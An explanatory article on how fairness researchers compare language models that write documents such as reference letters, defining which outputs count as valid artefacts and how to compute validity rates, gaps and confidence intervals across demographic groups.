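# Valid Task Artefacts and Fairness Comparisons Between Language Models

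## How bias is compared between models that write documents

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People use these models to draft letters, summaries and reports about other people, so researchers test them for bias by checking whether the text changes, usually for the worse, when the person it describes belongs to a different sex, race or other social group. They also rank the models by the results. Both the tests and the rankings depend on each model having produced the requested document, which sometimes does not happen.

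To test a model for gender bias, a researcher might give it a job candidate's biography and ask for a reference letter, then repeat the request with the name changed from Joseph to Kelly and the pronouns changed to match. (The names come from the title of *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), by Wan, Pu and colleagues.) If the model writes a letter both times, the researcher can compare how many sentences in each stress leadership. The model may instead refuse the request for Kelly, or repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit. A program can still count leadership sentences in these outputs, but the count would be meaningless.

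### Generate, filter, score, compare

Studies of bias in documents mostly run through four steps, whatever the document.

The researcher first generates texts from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that are identical except for a demographic cue, such as a name that signals the group. One attempt (a single request to the model) per prompt is too few, because models sample their output. At every step, the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software draws one at random. The same prompt therefore produces a different letter on each attempt, and sometimes it can produce a refusal instead. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit built on profiles of start-up founders, combines gender, origin, name, education and country of university into 216 profiles and sends each one 25 times, which makes 5,400 requests for one run of one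 model. According to the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), changing the length limit or the temperature (how strongly the draw favours likely tokens) can shift measured bias enough that the same metric on the same prompts supports opposite conclusions.

A validity filter, which can be a rule, a program or a person, then removes any text that does not count as the requested document. Wan and colleagues, for instance, scored only letters that met a set of criteria. A scorer gives each remaining text a number, such as its share of leadership sentences.

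In the last step the researcher compares averages. The difference between the average for men and the average for women is the content gap, and a common test divides it by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_f}{\sqrt{v_m/n_m + v_f/n_f}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean score for a group, $v$ is the variance of its scores, and $n$ is the number of letters scored, which can be much smaller than the number the researcher requested.

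Researchers compare bias between models by comparing how differently each model treats different groups. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made gender-swapped versions of the care records of 617 older people in London and had models including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma summarise both versions. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure of sentiment or wording. Gemma showed the most of the models tested. Its summaries focused more on men's physical and mental health and downplayed women's needs more often. On this evidence, a council choosing between the two would reasonably pick Llama 3, provided that both models had turned both versions of the records into summaries a care worker could use.

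### What a name signals

The paired design is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a field experiment in which they answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names drew more call-backs than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Because qualifications stay constant in this design, a difference in treatment must come from the name.

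A difference between names need not come from race or sex alone. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name seldom signals one clean attribute and can carry ancestry, class and other cultural associations together. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain label, and measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. The models answered with one word or number rather than writing documents. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue was the same, but shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66,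 so how race was signalled mattered more than which race was signalled. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers, and others that they got less favourable ones.

Strictly, a gap between Joseph and Kelly shows only a difference between those two names in that prompt. This limit applies to every result of this kind, including results about which name gets a letter at all.

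### Word lists, classifiers and judges

Researchers have three usual instruments for turning a letter into a number.

The simplest method is a word list. The researcher compiles words that suggest agency ("leader", "ambitious") and words that suggest warmth and helpfulness ("caring", "supportive"), and a program counts both. Anyone can check the count, but a document can describe a person as a leader without using any word on the list. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested word matching on sentences labelled as agentic or communal (the term for language about helping and caring), and it got 46.65% right. The two labels were about equally common, so random guessing would have done slightly better. A tool that scores positive and negative sentiment reached 52.28%.

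Instead, they recommend a trained classifier, a smaller model that has learned the distinction from labelled examples. Theirs was 91.69% accurate on biography sentences that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound agentic or communal. It had learned from similar sentences, so its accuracy on ordinary letters may well be lower. Classifiers can also be biased. The 2023 survey cites toxicity detectors that flag African-American English disproportionately often.

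More recent studies tend to use a second language model to judge the text. Checks on such judges are fairly reassuring for ordinary, well-formed text. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two people labelled 150 responses, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. When the judge labelled 200 responses a second time, 6% of its stereotype labels changed, mostly on long texts near the cut-off. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced its judge with a model from another company and found a similar pattern of gender differences, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.85.

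In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype, added typos, slang and broken punctuation, and asked four judges which of two people, if either, each response favoured. With about a third of the words exposed to all three kinds of noise, the verdict changed in 2.1% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 12.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Neutral verdicts became biased far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. A page of repeated phrases may not affect a judge as typos do, but the result is still a reason not to skip the filter and score everything, since broken text can add bias to the score that no reader would find in the words.

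The form of the question is also part of the test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran on decision tasks in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, while switching from rating applicants to ranking them produced effects about as large as the demographic ones.

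### Which harms a text score can register

A difference in wording matters because of how it affects people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy based on a review of computing research, sorts possible harms into types, three of which are relevant to the reference letter.

Demeaning portrayal occurs when a system presents a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect. Like stereotyping, it is a representational harm. If a model writes a letter praising Kelly's warmth and another praising Joseph's leadership, the harm is in the wording, so a text score can measure it directly, though only as well as the scoring method allows.

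Unequal allocation is harder to measure. The taxonomy uses the term for systems that withhold opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing or loans, from some groups. A reference letter doesn't allocate a job; a hiring committee does that later, using the letter as one of several documents. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, count this unclear link between generated content and who gains or loses from it among the basic difficulties of the field. The study *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* faced this difficulty with letters for surgical training posts. It found no significant gender difference in length or broad measures of language, but small differences in a few word categories, including personal pronouns and words about helping others. The study could not determine whether these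 differences would matter to a reviewer, which would require an experiment with reviewers.

Another harm is unequal quality of service, where a system works less well for some people. The taxonomy cites speech recognition that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In the letter example, the service fails when the model refuses or produces a page of repeated text. Someone, perhaps Kelly or her old manager, then has to ask again, reword the request or write the letter by hand. Counting failures by group can detect this harm, but a text score can't because there is no letter to score.

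Researchers classify harms differently. The 2023 survey counts poor performance for a group as representational harm, so a claim that a model shows little "representational harm" may or may not cover failed requests. One type of harm can also lead to another. According to the taxonomy, poor service in something like a job-application video can keep a person from getting the job. Failure to produce a requested letter could have the same effect.

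### From short test items to whole documents

For years, most bias tests did not ask models to write documents, so the problem of missing documents did not arise. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) sorts existing benchmarks into fill-in templates, multiple-choice questions and open-ended generation. Templates and multiple-choice questions are easy to run and score, but their fixed answers leave out most of what happens when a person uses a model.

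Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether short tests predict bias in longer texts. Their short test gave a model a phrase such as "accountant is" for each of 40 occupations and measured the probability that the next word would be male ("he", "his", "boy") or female. For the long tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to enter the occupation, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and practice paragraphs for English learners. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation and recorded the share about men, $p^m$, and about women, $p^f$. They summarised the results with three metrics. Neutrality averages the size of the imbalance, $|p^m - p^f|$, over occupations. Skew averages $p^m - p^f$, so male and female leanings can cancel out. Stereotype averages the share of texts about the occupation's majority sex minus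 the share about the other sex.

Results on the short test barely predicted results on the long tasks. Across seven models, the rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The long tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. On neutrality, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was the least biased of three sizes in the short test. Three of the nine long evaluations gave the same result, which is the number expected by chance.

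With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to clear the usual 5% threshold, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. In the appendix, Lum and colleagues also compared results within each Llama-2 model, averaging over ten wordings of the prompts. The short test ranked occupations by stereotype much as the user profiles and language exercises did (correlations of 0.67 to 0.89), but its relationship with the bedtime stories turned negative. The short test seems to detect something real about which jobs a model genders, but it is still a poor guide to which model to choose. The models are now out of date, but anyone who wants to use a short test as a stand-in for letters still has to show that it works as one.

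Later evidence also suggests that answer format affects measured bias, but sources disagree about which formats show more of it. *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, treats open-ended output as a risk factor because fill-in and short-answer formats show more bias than multiple choice. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found weaker signs of bias in open-ended answers from three small models, and the ranking of the models often reversed when the format changed. Bias in reference letters should therefore be measured by having the models write reference letters.

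Testing models on realistic documents requires researchers to decide which outputs count. Simpler tests avoid this problem because a probability for the next word always exists, and a multiple-choice answer either matches an option or does not. Lum and colleagues had to make three such decisions. In early trials, some models wrote about bedtime stories instead of telling one, so the researchers added "Once upon a time" to the prompt. The length limit cut some user profiles off in mid-sentence, but the researchers kept these because the person's gender was already clear. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns because their metrics could not account for them.

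These choices make sense for counting pronouns but not for other purposes. A profile that stops mid-sentence still reveals a gender, but no one could send a reference letter in that state. A bedtime story without "he" or "she" may be a good story, and is arguably the least stereotyped of the batch. Suppose a model writes 30 stories about a nurse, of which 20 avoid gendered pronouns, nine are about a woman and one is about a man. Once those 20 are dropped, the score is 90% female, the same as for a model that wrote 27 stories about women and three about men, even though a child would hear far fewer stories about women from the first model.

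The same difficulty is easier to see when a model writes a letter for Joseph but refuses to write one for Kelly. Only Joseph's letter gets a score, so the average for women comes from the letters the model did write for other women. It is unclear what a bias score describes when some of the outputs were never scored.

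## What makes a generated text a valid document

A valid artefact is an output that can serve as the requested document under criteria the researcher stated in advance, even if it is poor, inaccurate or unfair. The researcher needs these criteria to decide which outputs to score. When the requested document is a reference letter, a blank page and a finished letter about Kelly's work are easy to classify. Many outputs are harder, such as a letter with "[Your Name]" at the bottom, or a biography of Kelly that covers the right facts but isn't written as a letter.

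### Six tests in order

For a reference letter, the criteria can take the form of six tests:

1. Something came back: the output contains text.
2. It is complete: the text reaches an ending.
3. It is readable: a person can follow it from start to finish.
4. It is the requested kind of document, here a reference letter.
5. It concerns the right person and task: Kelly, and the job Kelly is applying for.
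6. Its intended user, here Kelly's former manager, could send it after no more than a stated amount of editing, say five minutes.

Let $T_j$ be 1 if an output passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. Under a definition that uses the first $k$ tests, an output counts as valid when

$$V_k = T_1 \times T_2 \times \cdots \times T_k = 1$$

Adding a test to the definition of a valid document can only remove outputs. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests for a letter about Kelly and a particular job. Of these, 97 return some text, 93 return complete text, and 92 return complete text that a person can follow. Only 86 of those 92 are letters, 85 are letters about Kelly and the right job, and 70 also need less than five minutes of editing. The validity rate is therefore 97% under the loosest definition and 70% under the strictest.

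The order of the six tests does not affect which outputs pass them all, but it means each failed output is counted only once, under the first test it fails. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, lets one piece of work fall into several failure categories, so adding up its category counts does not give a failure rate.

Benchmarks for office software already use a similar order. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. It sorted failures into missing documents, invalid files (mostly ones that Word cannot open), and valid files with the wrong edits. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of all tasks, and OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 56.5%. But Gemini returned no document in 41.7% of tasks. Among the documents returned, about 97% of Gemini's passed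 and about 90% of Opus 5's, which reverses the ranking. The ranking therefore depends on whether missing documents are counted. Gemini may have finished mainly the easier tasks, so its higher pass rate on returned documents doesn't show that it edits better.

Even the first test needs a more precise definition when a task has several parts. *EvoCowork* (2026), another office benchmark, records a delivery failure if any required file is missing or empty. A report without its spreadsheet would therefore fail, although a user might still want the report.

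### Ways of failing

The examples in this table are constructed.

| What came back | Example | First test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | A blank page | Something came back |
| Answer budget spent on reasoning | The model plans the letter until its allowance runs out, and the answer is blank | Something came back |
| Cut-off text | "Kelly led the team through its busiest year and" | Complete |
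| Repetition | "Kelly is a dedicated colleague. Kelly is a dedicated colleague. Kelly is" and so on to the length limit | Complete |
| Another genre | "Kelly grew up in Leeds and joined the firm in 2019", followed by the rest of a biography | Requested kind |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't write a reference for this person." | Requested kind |
| Wrong person or task | A full letter recommending Joseph, or recommending Kelly as a tenant | Right person and task |
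| Unfilled placeholders | "At [company], Kelly achieved [achievement]." | Usable |
| Commentary around the document | Two pages of writing tips with the letter in the middle | Usable, if removing the tips takes too long |
| Wrong format | A letter inside a block of computer code, when the manager needs a Word file | Usable, if converting it takes too long |

Some of these failures come partly from the study's settings. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the length limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In a separate comparison, answers at 1,024 and 4,096 tokens agreed 99.47% of the time. Setting the limit too low will produce cut-off letters that a user with normal settings would never see.

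Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the two often share one token limit. If the working uses all the tokens, the answer comes back empty. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) lost 42 of 234 first attempts this way, and it warns against limits below 2,000 tokens for such models when the prompt is elaborate. A higher limit does not always help. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that never stopped reasoning on some prompts, so the evaluators forced an end to it after 32,000 tokens. An empty answer may therefore be the researcher's fault if the limit was 500 tokens, but it is much more plausibly the model's if the limit was 32,000.

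Repetition varies in severity. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "tight loops", in which a model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the limit, producing a text nobody could use. A common remedy is to make tokens less likely once they have appeared, but a strong setting damaged ordinary sentences, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes milder repetition. In output from prompts without a topic, repeated stretches averaged 186 characters, or about two lines. If a letter repeats two lines and then carries on sensibly, the manager can delete the repeated lines, so a rule that rejects any repetition would be too strict for this purpose.

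### Quality, accuracy, format and fairness

A short letter can be valid but poor. With a greeting and a signature, "Kelly worked here for three years and did her job well. I recommend her for the post" would pass all six tests, but it is a weak recommendation. Usable letters can also differ systematically in quality. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates. The letters were similar in length and formality, but AI evaluators who saw only the letters still scored the most favoured model 0.45 points above their own average, on a ten-point scale, and the least favoured 0.53 points below it. Discarding letters that the evaluators disliked would remove part of the difference that the study was meant to measure.

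Conversely, a letter can score very well and still not be ready to send. American insurers often require a doctor to justify a treatment by letter before they agree to pay for it. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models write 135 of these letters from invented cases. Every model averaged above 97% on a rubric that covered clinical accuracy, argument and structure. Yet only 12 letters requested a period of authorisation, and only 45 contained the billing codes that many insurers need to process a request. The incomplete letters are valid if the doctor's office can add the missing items from its records in a minute, but most of them may fail if they go straight to the insurer, as the prompt stated.

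Factual accuracy is also separate from validity. A biography of Kelly can be correct in every detail and still fail because the manager asked for a letter. *In With the Old* (2026), a small test of legal drafting, found no invented facts in five corrected employment contracts, but only one of the contracts followed the drafting instructions.

How much format matters depends on who or what reads the text. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, studied Markdown, a markup language in which a row of backticks opens and closes a block of code. In their main test, 38.0% of outputs passed a light check of their contents but had faulty block boundaries. Software could end a block in the wrong place, though a person reading the same text on screen might not notice. Lee and Kang call these outputs "valid", meaning only that the length limit did not cut them off. A comparable fault in a letter might be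 a missed word count. Pagan and colleagues asked for 350 to 400 words and one model averaged 288, but a manager could still send a letter of that length. A page with a correct date, greeting and signature, on the other hand, would pass a format check even if its body were one sentence repeated forty times.

Fairness concerns how a model treats people relative to one another, so it usually can't be judged from a single recommendation letter. If a model praises Joseph's leadership and Kelly's warmth on the same evidence, both letters are valid, but the difference between them may well be unfair. A model that refuses both requests treats Joseph and Kelly equally but produces no letters.

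### Whether the score measures what it should

Construct validity concerns whether a measurement captures the concept it is named for, not whether the letter itself is valid. *BiAxisBias* (2026) points out that this is a question about how to interpret a score, and that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure something other than that concept.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a questionnaire designed to measure sexism in people, then had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates. Questionnaire answers were fairly stable under small changes of wording, though much less so when the order of the options changed. But models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth, so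 its questionnaire answers were usable but a poor guide to sexism in its letters. The researchers also had to leave one model, Centaur, out of this comparison because it did not follow the writing instructions well enough, a problem of artefact validity that better questionnaire items would not have solved.

Truong and colleagues describe how to turn a vague worry about unfairness into a score. The researcher states the concern in context, breaks it into measurable parts, chooses a scoring procedure, and applies it to data. They argue that people often skip the second step. Their examples are three popular measures of stereotyping. One counts distinctive words, another compares sentiment, and the third adds up emotion ratings. All three are meant to measure roughly the same thing, but their scales are not comparable, and none has a threshold above which a difference counts as unfair.

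For the first step, they recommend a template from earlier work in which the researcher names an amount, a concept, the instances to measure and the population they come from. The definition of a valid artefact belongs in the slot for instances. For example, "leadership language in replies to requests for reference letters" covers refusals and blank pages, while the similar phrase "leadership language in reference letters" does not.

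The choice of benefit matters in the same way. Truong and colleagues build on a principle called fair equality of chances:

$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

Here $b$ is the benefit or harm a person receives, $F$ is its distribution, $d$ stands for factors that justify different treatment, such as relevant experience, and $s$ and $s'$ are groups that should make no difference, such as women and men. The principle holds if equally qualified women and men face the same distribution of benefits. The researcher's choice of $b$ partly determines which outputs count. If $b$ is how far the output helps the candidate, a blank page has a value, presumably zero, and belongs in the distribution. It drops out if $b$ is the share of sentences about leadership, because that share is undefined for a page with no sentences.

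### Hard cases

A letter signed "[Your Name]" should normally pass, because the manager can type their name in seconds. *All aboard the ChatGPT steamroller*, a 2023 guide for healthcare professionals, describes such placeholders as a normal feature of ChatGPT's drafts and advises users to leave real patient details out of the prompt and add them afterwards. A placeholder such as "[describe Kelly's main achievement]" is much worse, because the manager has to write the part they wanted help with. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, counts placeholders as missing items, which makes sense when the task is to find those items. For letters, it seems better to ask what is missing and whether the user already has it. A signature may not affect the bias score anyway, since *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* describes removing greetings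 and signatures before counting words.

Sometimes a model adds a disclaimer, such as "I don't know Kelly, so please check the details", and then writes a full letter. The letter is valid because the manager can delete the disclaimer. The scorer should read only the letter, since an employer would not see the disclaimer. This reasoning doesn't hold if software sends the whole output to the employer without anyone reading it first.

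Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, faced the problem of invented achievements in Appraiser, a tool that drafts school testimonials from facts and descriptions supplied by teachers. Before a wider release, GovTech tested the tool for bias with Resaro, a company that audits AI systems. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes 3,520 testimonials for made-up students, whose eight names each signalled a gender and one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian). The auditors compared the testimonials' sentiment, formality and share of adjectives in seven categories, including leadership and concern for others. After controlling for the students' attributes, they found no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The teacher's description of a student had more effect, with mentions of a competitive nature leading to more adjectives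 about assertiveness.

The team also read a sample of the testimonials and found that a small proportion contained invented material, ranging from unsupported inferences to made-up traits. GovTech did not consider this a serious obstacle because teachers edit each draft and school heads then vet it. According to *Resaro's Bias Audit*, a summary on the UK government's website, the developers later dealt with the problem through product design and guardrails.

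Under the six tests, most of these drafts would be valid, because their intended user is a teacher who knows the student and can cross out a false claim. The same text would be unsafe to send straight to a university. GovTech's argument depends on teachers noticing the inventions, and a plausible compliment is easy to miss. The fairness result also covers only the wording. An invented "natural leader" raises the leadership score as much as a true one, so the audit could not distinguish inventing leadership for boys and kindness for girls from describing real traits differently. Counting the invented claims for each group would separate the two.

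Some studies of reference letters give the model so little information that it almost has to invent details. For *What’s in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) generated 1,400 letters with prompts such as "Write a letter of recommendation for [name] for a research position", using a real first name each time. The prompts contained no facts about the candidate's career, so any specific achievement in a letter was invented. If the researchers had rejected every letter with an invented fact, they might have had almost nothing to analyse. The letters are still valid for studying how ChatGPT's language changes with a name, but they are not evidence that a manager could have sent them.

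A lukewarm letter should also count as valid, even though it could keep the candidate from getting the job. Kaplan and colleagues cite research on letters written by people, in which women more often received minimal assurances such as "She can do the job" where a stronger letter would say "She is the best for the job". Kelly might not want to use such a letter, but the manager who requested it is the intended user and could send it as it stands. A researcher who discarded weak letters because they would harm Kelly would be removing evidence of the harm the study was meant to detect. Outright coldness did not seem to be a problem in ChatGPT's letters at the time, since nearly all of them were so positive that the researchers dropped their measure of overall tone for lack of variation.

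The last case is a justified refusal. Suppose the manager asks for a letter stating that Kelly holds a medical licence, after telling the model that she doesn't. The model is right to refuse, and the refusal is still not a letter. It therefore counts as an invalid artefact, and the researcher can record separately that refusing was appropriate. "Invalid" describes the output and implies no criticism of the model. (Whether a refusal harms the person who asked is a different matter again.)

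### Is validity a value judgement?

These criteria may look like value judgements presented as technical rules. Someone decided that the manager's use counts and Kelly's doesn't, and that five minutes of editing is acceptable. Edits that take a fluent writer five minutes could take half an hour for someone working in a second language. A researcher who wanted a model to look fair could also adjust the criteria until the awkward outputs were classified in the model's favour.

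The objection is partly right. Truong and colleagues make a similar point about fairness measures, saying that a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not in a mental health service. Technical facts alone cannot determine where to set such a threshold.

Much of what makes a document valid follows from its purpose. A blank page can't serve as a reference for anyone, and neither can a letter about the wrong person. The last test requires the most judgement, because the researcher has to choose a user and a limit on editing. Researchers can base that choice on evidence about what users need. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), 258 of 480 replies from current models failed, mostly because of gaps in the information.

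The researcher should write down the remaining choices before scoring anything. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents that carry out work for clients, offers a sensible way to do this by separating necessary conditions from general preferences. Work that fails any necessary condition cannot be accepted, while a rubric fixed in advance covers the preferences. For Kelly's letter, the necessary conditions might be that it names her, recommends her for the right job and reaches an ending, while length and layout would be preferences. *DelegateEval* also keeps the first version on record when a later one is acceptable. For letters, this would mean keeping a failed first attempt in the data even if a second request succeeded.

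Reasonable people will still disagree about what counts as valid, so researchers should report results under both a strict and a lenient definition. The results can differ greatly. On the hardest 50 tasks in *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing office files, three systems delivered complete sets of valid files for 46, 50 and 49 tasks. None of them passed the strict test on any task, because it also required every requested change and no unwanted ones. *The Last Mile Is the File* cautions, however, that a strict score of zero can hide very different amounts of successful work.

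For reference letters, the lenient definition could stop after the test for the right person and task, and the strict one could allow no editing. If women's letters contain less leadership language under both definitions, the amount of editing permitted matters little to that conclusion. If the gap appears under only one, it depends on the letters that meet only the lenient definition, and the researcher should read those letters and check which candidates they were for. *BiAxisBias* mentions a more thorough version of this approach, multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many defensible choices.

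## How validity rates are defined and measured

Once a researcher has decided what counts as a valid letter, the validity rate is a simple fraction. For model $m$ and group $g$ on a given task,

$$V_{m,g} = \frac{\text{valid artefacts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

If a model writes a valid letter in 90 of 100 attempts for Joseph and 80 of 100 for Kelly, its validity rates are 90% and 80%, and the validity gap is 10 percentage points. The model's overall rate of 85% does not show this gap.

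Many studies compare the two letters in each counterfactual pair, so they also need the pair validity rate:

$$P_m = \frac{\text{pairs in which both outputs are valid}}{\text{pairs attempted}}$$

The number of pairs that remain depends on both the group rates and how many prompts fail for both names. If all ten of Joseph's failures fall on prompts that also fail for Kelly, 80 of the 100 pairs remain, compared with 70 if none do.

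*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which covers treatment decisions rather than documents, used a pair of responses only when both were valid. This excluded little data, since only 70 of 58,080 responses were invalid. The paper also tested whether invalid responses were more common for particular patient identities and found no sign that they were, but with so few invalid responses, the test could have detected only a large imbalance.

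An invalid answer removes more data when a score is calculated over larger units. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame each person in a story deserved. An invalid answer removed one question from the accuracy score, but it removed the whole story from the score for ranking the people in it. Overall, 98.49% of answers were valid. Yu and colleagues report validity rates separately from accuracy because a model can agree well with human judgement when its answers are valid and still be unreliable at giving valid answers.

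Validity rates for each group can reveal a problem that the overall rate hides. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of making a model answer survey questions as a member of a demographic group. OpinionGPT, a model tuned for this purpose, gave more invalid answers than a model simply told which persona to adopt, and its invalid rate varied much more between groups.

### What counts as an attempt

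The formula for a validity rate can leave unclear which attempts to count in the denominator. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests for a letter about Kelly. The model returns 80 valid letters and 12 invalid texts, five requests time out, and three fail because of an error on the provider's server. The researcher then retries all 20 failures once and gets ten more letters.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
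|---|---|---|
| All first requests | 80 / 100 | 80.0% |
| First requests, without provider errors | 80 / 97 | 82.5% |
| First requests, without provider errors or time-outs | 80 / 92 | 87.0% |
| All requests, including retries | 90 / 120 | 75.0% |
| Prompts that produced a letter within two tries | 90 / 100 | 90.0% |

An attempt is one request, so the validity rate is 80% for first attempts and 75% for all attempts. The 90% figure is useful to someone willing to ask twice, but it should have a different name because it measures something else.

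Provider errors are the easiest failures to justify excluding from the validity rate, because a server fault reveals little about the model. Researchers should still report the number of these errors for each group, since some services may return an error when a content filter blocks the answer, which is closer to a refusal. Excluding time-outs is harder to justify, because a model stuck in a repetition loop may run until the request times out, and the rate is supposed to count that kind of failure.

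Retries also shrink the gap between groups. If each try succeeds independently with probability $v$, the chance of getting a letter within $k$ tries is $1-(1-v)^k$. With two tries, rates of 90% for Joseph and 80% for Kelly become 99% and 96%, so the gap falls from ten percentage points to three. Kelly's manager still has to ask again twice as often as Joseph's.

Sometimes no one can reconstruct the rate from the records. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that make clinical decisions about invented patients. When a locally run model's output did not fit the required format, the software retried once at a temperature of 0.2, but it did not log these retries in the main runs. The researchers disclose this and that they dropped a seventh model because its output was unusable.

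A retry caused a more serious problem in their pilot. After an initial refusal, they reissued one prompt for the reference patient with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic. The other patients' prompts lacked this explanation, so they could no longer attribute differences at that step to the patient's description. A retry should therefore repeat the original prompt exactly.

The protocol can fix the validity rate in advance. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), one model labelled comments as toxic or not, and the auditors dropped the four answers out of 182,176 that their software could not parse. For a second task, guessing people's occupations from biographies, they used software that restricted the model to one of 25 job titles. Every answer was therefore valid, regardless of what the model would have written without this restriction.

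A protocol can also reduce a model's validity rate to zero. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians, excluded a small reasoning model after a pilot in which every answer failed because the reasoning used up the output allowance. A model's validity rate on one task can also be a poor guide to its rate on another. Among the seven models the audit kept, failure rates were below 2% on nearly every task, but Mistral 7B failed 14.1% of the time when ranking its top three physicians and 32.0% of the time on a retest.

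### Intervals for a rate and for a gap

A validity rate from 100 attempts is only an estimate. A simple confidence interval that behaves well near 0% and 100% adds about two successes and two failures to the data before calculating. For $x$ valid outputs in $n$ attempts,

$$\tilde V = \frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2}, \qquad \tilde V \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde V(1-\tilde V)}{n+z^2}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Joseph's 90 letters in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 82.4% to 94.7%. For Kelly's 80, it runs from 71.0% to 86.7%.

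These intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether there is a gap. For that, the researcher needs an interval for the difference itself. When the attempts for the two groups are independent, the usual approximation is

$$(V_1 - V_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V_1(1-V_1)}{n_1} + \frac{V_2(1-V_2)}{n_2}}$$

The estimated gap is 10 points, plus or minus 9.8, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 points. With 1,000 attempts per group and the same rates, the margin falls to 3.1 points.

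Counterfactual pairs can do better than this, because a prompt that is hard for Joseph is often hard for Kelly too. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only Joseph's letter is valid and $c$ the number in which only Kelly's is. Over $n$ pairs, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, with the interval

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose both letters are valid in 78 of the 100 pairs, only Joseph's in 12, only Kelly's in two, and neither in eight. The rates are still 90% and 80%, but the interval for the gap now runs from 2.9 to 17.1 points.

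These formulas all treat each prompt, or each pair, as independent. If a researcher sends 40 biographies 25 times each, the 1,000 letters contain much less information about new biographies than 1,000 letters from 1,000 biographies would. Researchers often correct for this by recomputing the rate on many random resamples of whole biographies, keeping each biography's 25 letters together. Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole patient cases, and Yu and colleagues resample groups of questions about the same scenario.

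A validity rate of 100% also needs a confidence interval. If a model produces $n$ valid letters in $n$ attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (a one-sided 95% limit), which is 3% after 100 letters.

### The first letter study to report a rate

In 2023, Wan and colleagues reported validity rates for reference letters, which they called the "generation success rate". They took Wikipedia biographies from ten fields, such as acting, comedy and sport, and made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words. This produced 3,014 biographies for each gender. They then told the model that it was a prestigious member of the person's profession and asked it to write a recommendation letter based on the biography.

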